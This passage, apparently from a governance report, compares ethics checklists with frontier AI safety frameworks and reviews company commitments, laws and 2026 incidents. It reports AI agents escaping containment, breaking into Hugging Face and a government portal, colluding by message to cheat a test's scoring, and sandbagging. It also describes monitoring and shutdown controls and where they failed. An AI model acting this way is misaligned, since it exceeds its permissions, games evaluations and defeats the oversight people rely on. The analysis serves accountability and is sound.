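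Much will therefore depend on inspectors. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so even a small chance of detection could deter a large company. The European Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision. It also cited forecasts of up to €65 billion in yearly AI investment by 2025. At €170,000 per system, that would pay for about 380,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. These figures are rough because not all investment goes into new systems. But if all 27 countries employed the full 25 people, each official would have 28 to 85 new high-risk systems to supervise every year.

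## How frontier safety frameworks compare with ethics checklists

The companies that build the most capable AI models also assess themselves, but for a narrower set of dangers than ALTAI covers. In a frontier safety framework, a company says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No law required them to do so, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework".

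### The steps in a framework

The details differ between companies, but the process usually has five steps:

1. The company names a danger, such as a person with basic scientific training using the model to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious.
3. It tests the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold.
4. If so, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the model itself.
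5. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it.

Frontier safety frameworks address extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A hiring model that rejects qualified women would not meet these criteria, so a company could sell one and still comply with its framework.

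A threshold also needs a baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold.

### One threshold, from danger to release

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A model is Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems,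 or OpenAI itself.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

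No test score corresponds to "Critical", so someone had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system amounts to success against "many" important systems. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text does not contain that standard, so OpenAI writes it when a model needs it and can end the halt once it is satisfied with what it has written.

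OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It paused certain training for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until 28 August. It also moved risky work into isolated environments and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

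OpenAI then tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

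OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

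The process took 27 days from the first warning to the release, and it delayed work that OpenAI wanted to do. None of the published ALTAI assessments had a comparable effect. But the framework wasn't the only reason for the pause, which OpenAI also attributes to a separate incident that summer, when its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

This was version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, reports that the company was still writing a framework for its newer practices.

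### What companies promised in Seoul

Most of these frameworks follow from a promise that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK and South Korea announced it together, and the text is on the UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names 13 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The other three were Meta, xAI and Inflection AI. More joined by February 2025, and Longterm Wiki gives the total as 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

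The text has three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their most advanced models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards.

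Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* highlights the boldest promise, which is not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot reduce its risks enough. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the commitments are closer to a promise to write a good checklist than to a checklist. They also provide for no inspector and no penalty.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of the frameworks that companies later published. All 12 explain who is accountable and how the company will update the document. Nine cover how often to test, and eight give conditions for halting development.

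Only seven of the 12 frameworks cover capability elicitation, which means trying hard to get a model's best performance in a test. A model can look harmless when testers give it poor instructions or too few tools. A company that skips this step may therefore conclude that its model is below a threshold, and a patient user may get much more out of the model soon after release.

METR's counts show which subjects a company addresses but not how firmly it commits. For example, METR lists Anthropic among the companies with halting conditions. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. It also aims to meet its own strictest recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause.

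### The same six questions for both tools

| | ALTAI | Frontier safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the questions? | Experts appointed by the European Commission | The company |
| Who answers them? | The organisation's employees, sometimes just one | The company's testers, sometimes with outside specialists |
| What evidence do the answers need? | None | Results of tests on the model |
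| What follows from a bad answer? | Advice that the organisation can ignore | Stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt, under the company's own rules |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses | The framework and reports on models, often with parts removed |
| Who can check? | Nobody | Staff, invited reviewers and, for some duties, regulators |

Frontier safety frameworks improve on ethics checklists most in the evidence they use. Four assessments of a Norwegian marketplace's recommender gave it transparency scores ranging from 0 to 4, partly because nobody had test results. Two teams that test the same model on the same 20 software flaws should get much more similar results, and if they don't, they can look for the reason.

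Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A single working attack on a browser proves that the model can produce one, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Models may also perform below their real ability in a test (called sandbagging), and OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. OpenAI's framework recommends assuming the highest plausible level of ability in such cases, which is sensible but again leaves the company to decide what is plausible.

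Another advantage of frontier safety frameworks is that companies publish them. Anthropic keeps its current and earlier policies on one page, with explanations of the changes, so anyone can see which promises it has dropped. An outsider who knows a company's rules can also point out when it breaks them. Nobody can do this with an ALTAI diagram, even a published one, because the organisation never promised to act on its scores.

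Frontier safety frameworks are easier to monitor than ethics checklists, partly because so few companies have them. METR can read every framework line by line, and journalists report when a leading developer changes a paragraph. No one could give the same attention to the hundreds of thousands of organisations that use AI.

### Companies that set their own exam

A company that writes its own framework chooses which dangers count. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Cyberattacks are one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks most closely, but Anthropic's table of thresholds omits them. The table covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that could sabotage their developers' work, and the automation of research. Each company may have good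 reasons for its choices. An organisation using ALTAI can also skip a question, but the question stays on a public list that the organisation doesn't control.

The company also decides how much safety is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but says the sections on safeguards don't commit OpenAI to much because they don't state a level of assurance. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean reducing the chance of disaster to one in a thousand or one in a million. ALTAI's expert group had the same trouble with the word "adequate", but the consequences of a generous reading are much worse in a frontier safety framework.

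In the companies' defence, few outsiders know enough about the newest models to write better thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be sufficient. It thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

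Until then, outside checks are limited. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Anthropic must get an external review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps to govern Anthropic can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they are free to publish their criticisms. But they receive only the report and answers to some of their questions, and the policy does not guarantee them access to the model.

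Anthropic also pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. This may have little effect, since outside certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no clear effect on emissions. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the April 2026 version is an improvement but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

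Weak checks matter more when the stakes are higher. If an assessment of a product recommender misses one serious problem in twenty, the owner can usually fix that problem later. The same error rate would be alarming for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

### The argument from competition

A company that delays a product because of a bad ALTAI score may lose some sales. A frontier developer that halts may also fall behind its rivals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI allow for this in their frameworks. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*,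 OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment does not increase the overall risk.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful ones would also lose their ability to do safety research on the newest models.

To see what this argument requires, suppose a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 3, for a total of 4. If the careful company pauses, the total falls to 3, unless the pause makes its rivals more dangerous. The pause makes the world less safe only if the rivals' share rises above 4 points, an increase of more than a third. That could happen if the careful company's research had been making everyone's models safer, or if its customers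 moved to a reckless competitor. It would be much less likely if the rivals were going to release the same models anyway.

Anthropic's policy includes no such figures, and reasonable people will disagree about them. The larger problem is that every company can regard itself as the careful one and make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

Anthropic makes it harder to casually justify a risky decision by citing its rivals' behaviour. It has to publish its comparison with them, and if that comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve.

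### How much is still voluntary

Lawmakers have started to turn these frameworks into legal duties, much as the EU did with the seven requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

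| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Duties under the Act since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main requirements | Write and follow a framework, report to the regulator before releasing a model, usually use outside evaluators | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model | Much the same as California |
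| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Enforcement | The Commission's AI Office | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General, with a new office to oversee developers |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
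| Does it set the substance? | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |

A company that refuses to sign the voluntary EU code, as Meta did in 2025, must still show the AI Office by other means that it assesses and reduces the risks of its models.

The code sets part of a framework's content by requiring every signatory to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. This has already affected OpenAI, which had dropped manipulation from the dangers it tracks but included it in a separate document for its legal duties, announced that May (OpenAI, 2026). Companies still propose how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can challenge their answer.

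In California, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. The state does not decide whether the thresholds are adequate. A company could set a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed it. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company these duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

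California defines the harm companies must address, and its definition is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's voluntary framework refers to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, notes that the voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses California's definition in separate compliance documents. A company's most ambitious promises may therefore appear only in its voluntary framework, where it is less clear that a court could enforce them.

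The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a standard for the model itself as well as for the paperwork. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The state laws make it riskier for a company to break its promises quietly, but the company can still change those promises. Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

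## What AI companies did under their frontier safety commitments

AI companies can rewrite their safety promises, so it matters whether they have kept them. Researchers have examined the text of the promises, what companies disclose about keeping them, and what companies do. Outsiders can score the published text, but conduct is much harder to check because most of it happens inside the company.

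### What the ratings measure

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following year. Among other things, the companies promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

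In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on the evidence each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

These scores measure what the companies disclosed. The companies had promised public reports for only one of the eight commitments, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but a company with good security has some reason not to describe it in public. The average score for protecting weights was about 17%. (The study also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

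High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but eight of them made no models that produce either.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, which was also a problem for ALTAI's users. For example, Meta got the point for the commitment to protect children because it works with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

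The study can't show that the commitments changed anything, because it scored the companies only once. Its search also covered actions from the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. The same kind of self-selection makes users of a voluntary checklist look better than non-users.

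The promise companies made in Seoul is easier to check because it was to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks ten months after that deadline. There were 20 signatories, so by that count at most 60% published on time.

Some of the twelve also had frameworks before they signed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris summit, lists as its first item of progress a framework that OpenAI had published in December 2023, five months before it made the commitment. Anthropic's framework was even older. But Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026.

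Stelling and colleagues also scored the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most frameworks could improve a great deal without new methods. Because the scores rate the text of the frameworks, a company could also raise its score through better writing.

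The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The 37 indicators cover what companies wrote, disclosed and did. They include the quality of each company's framework, its response to serious incidents, and its models' results on safety tests.

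Two of the indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The seven experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

| Rating | What it measures | Companies | Range | Anthropic |
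| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Disclosure | 16 | 13% to 83% | 80% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Text | 12 | 8% to 34% | 34% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | A mixture | 9 | F to C+ | C+ |

Anthropic's three results can all be right. It publishes more about its practices than most companies do, and its framework is the best of the twelve, although all twelve would be weak by the safety standards of a nuclear power station.

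### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. GovAI explains that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when models advance faster than the safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a conditional promise to delay development.

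Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. Anthropic had no one to hold it to its promise in this way. It could rewrite its policy when it chose, and one of its original commitments was to update the policy regularly.

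Whether Anthropic broke its promise or only changed it therefore depends partly on what counts as breaking a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced and explained the change, which is much better than quietly ignoring the old policy. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, which give outsiders more to examine.

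But a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company most wants to withdraw it. Anthropic could have made the same argument about competition in 2023, when it already had strong rivals. By 2026 the models had become far more capable, which made a pause both more likely and more harmful to the company.

Anthropic put four versions of its frontier safety policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, as many as in the previous two and a half years, so anyone who relies on the policy now has to check it often. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most versions, which makes those changes easy to find.

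The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the finding suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement, though California's law and the EU's code of practice already applied by then. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would support a slowdown, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

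The sharpest public criticism came on 18 November 2026, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objects that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

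The signatories included accelerationists, who want faster AI development and are unlikely to want Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. They may object mainly to Anthropic presenting itself as the careful company. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular policy. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which gives Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies in its index. The two judgements are compatible because the highest-graded company can still be unsafe.

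The statement comes close to an accusation of ethics washing. The accusation is easier to answer on pausing, because Anthropic's new policy openly states that the company might not pause alone. It is stronger against the company's general reputation for caution, which the old pledge helped to build.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A company's response when something goes wrong reveals more than its promises and ratings do. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of its systems and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

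The harm in this case came from a safety procedure, since frontier safety frameworks call for this kind of test. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level, and the models in the July test were below it. A company could therefore follow such a framework fully and still have too little protection around an unreleased model.

OpenAI then took a series of steps, and the table gives the most likely prompt for each.

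| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Most likely prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| By 20 July | Paused staff access to a model built for long tasks, then restored some of it | Failures that its tests had missed |
| From 7 August | Monitored all use of Astra with tools | The framework's Critical threshold |
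| August | Paused some training for two weeks | The break-in and the threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A second escape |
| 18 November | Described safety reviews before a model moves to wider use | The break-in |

The company's explanations are the main evidence for the last column, and a company may prefer to credit its own foresight. The scope of the measures helps check those explanations. In August, OpenAI began to require its new monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had not reached the Critical level, so the reason for that rule can't have been the threshold but could have been the break-in. OpenAI started the additional monitoring of Astra on the day it concluded that the model might be Critical, which is good evidence that the framework prompted that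 monitoring.

The two-week pause is harder to attribute because OpenAI cites both the break-in and the warning about Astra. The break-in alone probably justified stopping work while engineers repaired the isolation, but without the warning, the company might have resumed sooner or applied weaker controls.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused its long-task model in July after staff saw new kinds of failure during limited use, which none of its existing tests had caught. The pause was unrelated to any threshold. OpenAI built new tests from these failures before restoring limited access. This was a sensible response, but the episode shows the weakness of a framework that relies on tests written in advance.

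### The second escape

On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the internet traffic filter and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. The agent was trying to answer a research question, so the immediate harm was small, but the failure of the controls was more serious. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

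In August, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a most serious alert was false. If the September alert was in this category, they were about two hours late. Readers of the August statement could not have predicted that the response would fail even though the monitoring worked.

After the escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. The escape was clearly the main cause, and OpenAI's own report on the incident links it to the pause.

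On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. It requires developers to show why work should go on, whereas the usual threshold approach lets work go on unless a test reveals a danger. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misbehaving models. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star".

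OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the main controls:

- **Research.** Models train without an internet connection. If the monitoring detects that one has got online, the work stops automatically.
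- **Use by staff.** Models can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so OpenAI first tests whether they try to get around security limits.
- **Public release.** OpenAI adds more safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models, and investigates misuse afterwards.

A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use. This closes much of the gap that the July break-in exposed, because the protections no longer depend on a model reaching the Critical level. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have helped little in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Automatic stopping would address that delay more directly, if it works next time.

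OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough. In aviation and nuclear power, a company usually also needs a regulator to accept its safety case.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts of what the agents did.

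They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The ratings of companies' promises lack evidence of this quality because the raters could not read companies' internal records.

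OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigation's report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They focused mostly on one week in July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the report provides good evidence about the agents' conduct but little about the company's.

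A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. That is a fair standard for a serious accident. Outsiders still learned more from the six-day visit than they would have without it, and no framework had obliged OpenAI to allow it.

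On 16 November OpenAI went further and announced that four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These rules will matter most if an assessor wants to publish findings that embarrass the company.

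California sued OpenAI on the same day. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation, still unproven, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit can't have prompted the pauses, which were over by then, or the assessments, which must have taken OpenAI longer than a day to arrange. But OpenAI could have expected legal trouble, because the break-in had already led to a Senate investigation.

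The lawsuit may affect how companies write future frameworks. A developer that publishes a detailed account of how its models could cause harm gives a state's lawyers evidence that it foresaw the danger. Courts might use such accounts to hold companies to their promises, which would strengthen the frameworks, but companies might also respond by promising less and describing fewer dangers.

Outsiders also depend on companies to report incidents promptly. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities only heard about it in September, according to TechSpot. Under OpenAI's current disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settles disagreements.

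### Did the frameworks change behaviour?

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is the clearest case of a framework causing a company to take a burdensome step. A threshold written in April 2025 required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI added monitoring the day it thought a model might have crossed it. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at release. A company with no framework might have done the same, but it would have had to decide what counted as dangerous while its staff were waiting to launch.

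Frameworks have probably also made companies test more and publish more of the results. The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for testing whether its models can do research by themselves or scheme against their developers, and OpenAI for its broad use of outside testers. Researchers can dispute a published test result, but not a company's unpublished judgment that its model is safe.

In another restricted release, in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations used it to secure their software (Epoch AI, June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*). Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but its framework probably did not require the restriction, because its table of thresholds doesn't cover cyberattacks. The decision is evidence that Anthropic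 will sometimes give up sales for safety, but weaker evidence that its framework makes it do so.

Governments have also restricted models. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some apparently voluntary progress is therefore preparation for the law.

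Critics can argue that companies tend to keep the promises that help their business and neglect or weaken those that cost them money. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study had reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only Anthropic had shown evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Such programmes cost money and attract no customers. Four leading companies kept their frameworks but weakened the pledge to pause, the part that could cost them most.

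The institute's reviewers found the connection between tests and decisions weak elsewhere too. At xAI, no procedure linked a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the company could discover a danger and carry on without breaking its own rules. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without executives' agreement.

OpenAI's pauses complicate both the critics' case and the companies' argument about competition. OpenAI paused alone the month after the institute noted that no company would commit to stopping first, and did so again in September. The second pause lasted 11 days, about 6% of a six-month development cycle. A leading company can evidently pause for that long without an agreement. The pauses don't show that it could stop for a year, or that it would cancel a model permanently.

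Incidents prompted these pauses more than thresholds did. With ordinary software, a company can reasonably learn from accidents and then repair its controls. But the frameworks exist because some accidents with frontier AI might be too large to learn from, and it is harder to be confident that a company would stop before the first of those.

### Amodei's proposal for binding rules

If no company can safely pause alone, a law could make all of them pause together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September 2026. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out possible legislation. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60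 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The proposal follows from the reasons Anthropic gave in February. It would also supply most of what a voluntary framework lacks. With evaluators inside a company, someone is more likely to notice a broken promise, and blocking training is a heavier penalty than bad publicity. For a developer that produces a much stronger model every six months, the waiting period could stretch the cycle to eight or nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime.

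The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's call in September. OpenAI wants the companies to act collectively and governments to intervene to slow the pace when safety falls behind. Companies have a practical reason to prefer a law to a private agreement, since competitors that agree to slow down may be accused of running a cartel. Sam Altman's support for Amodei has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

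*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable. If outside testing cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 2% at one earning $500 million. Large companies can also afford lobbyists to influence what the tests contain, much as industry representatives influenced the EU's ethics guidelines.

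The waiting period would delay whichever company had just built a much stronger model and give its rivals two or three months to catch up. A market leader trying to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for that, although a company that expected to fall behind might. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the rules only above a certain level of model ability and having a public body write the tests. Small developers far from the frontier would then be exempt, and Anthropic would be among the first companies to face the delay.
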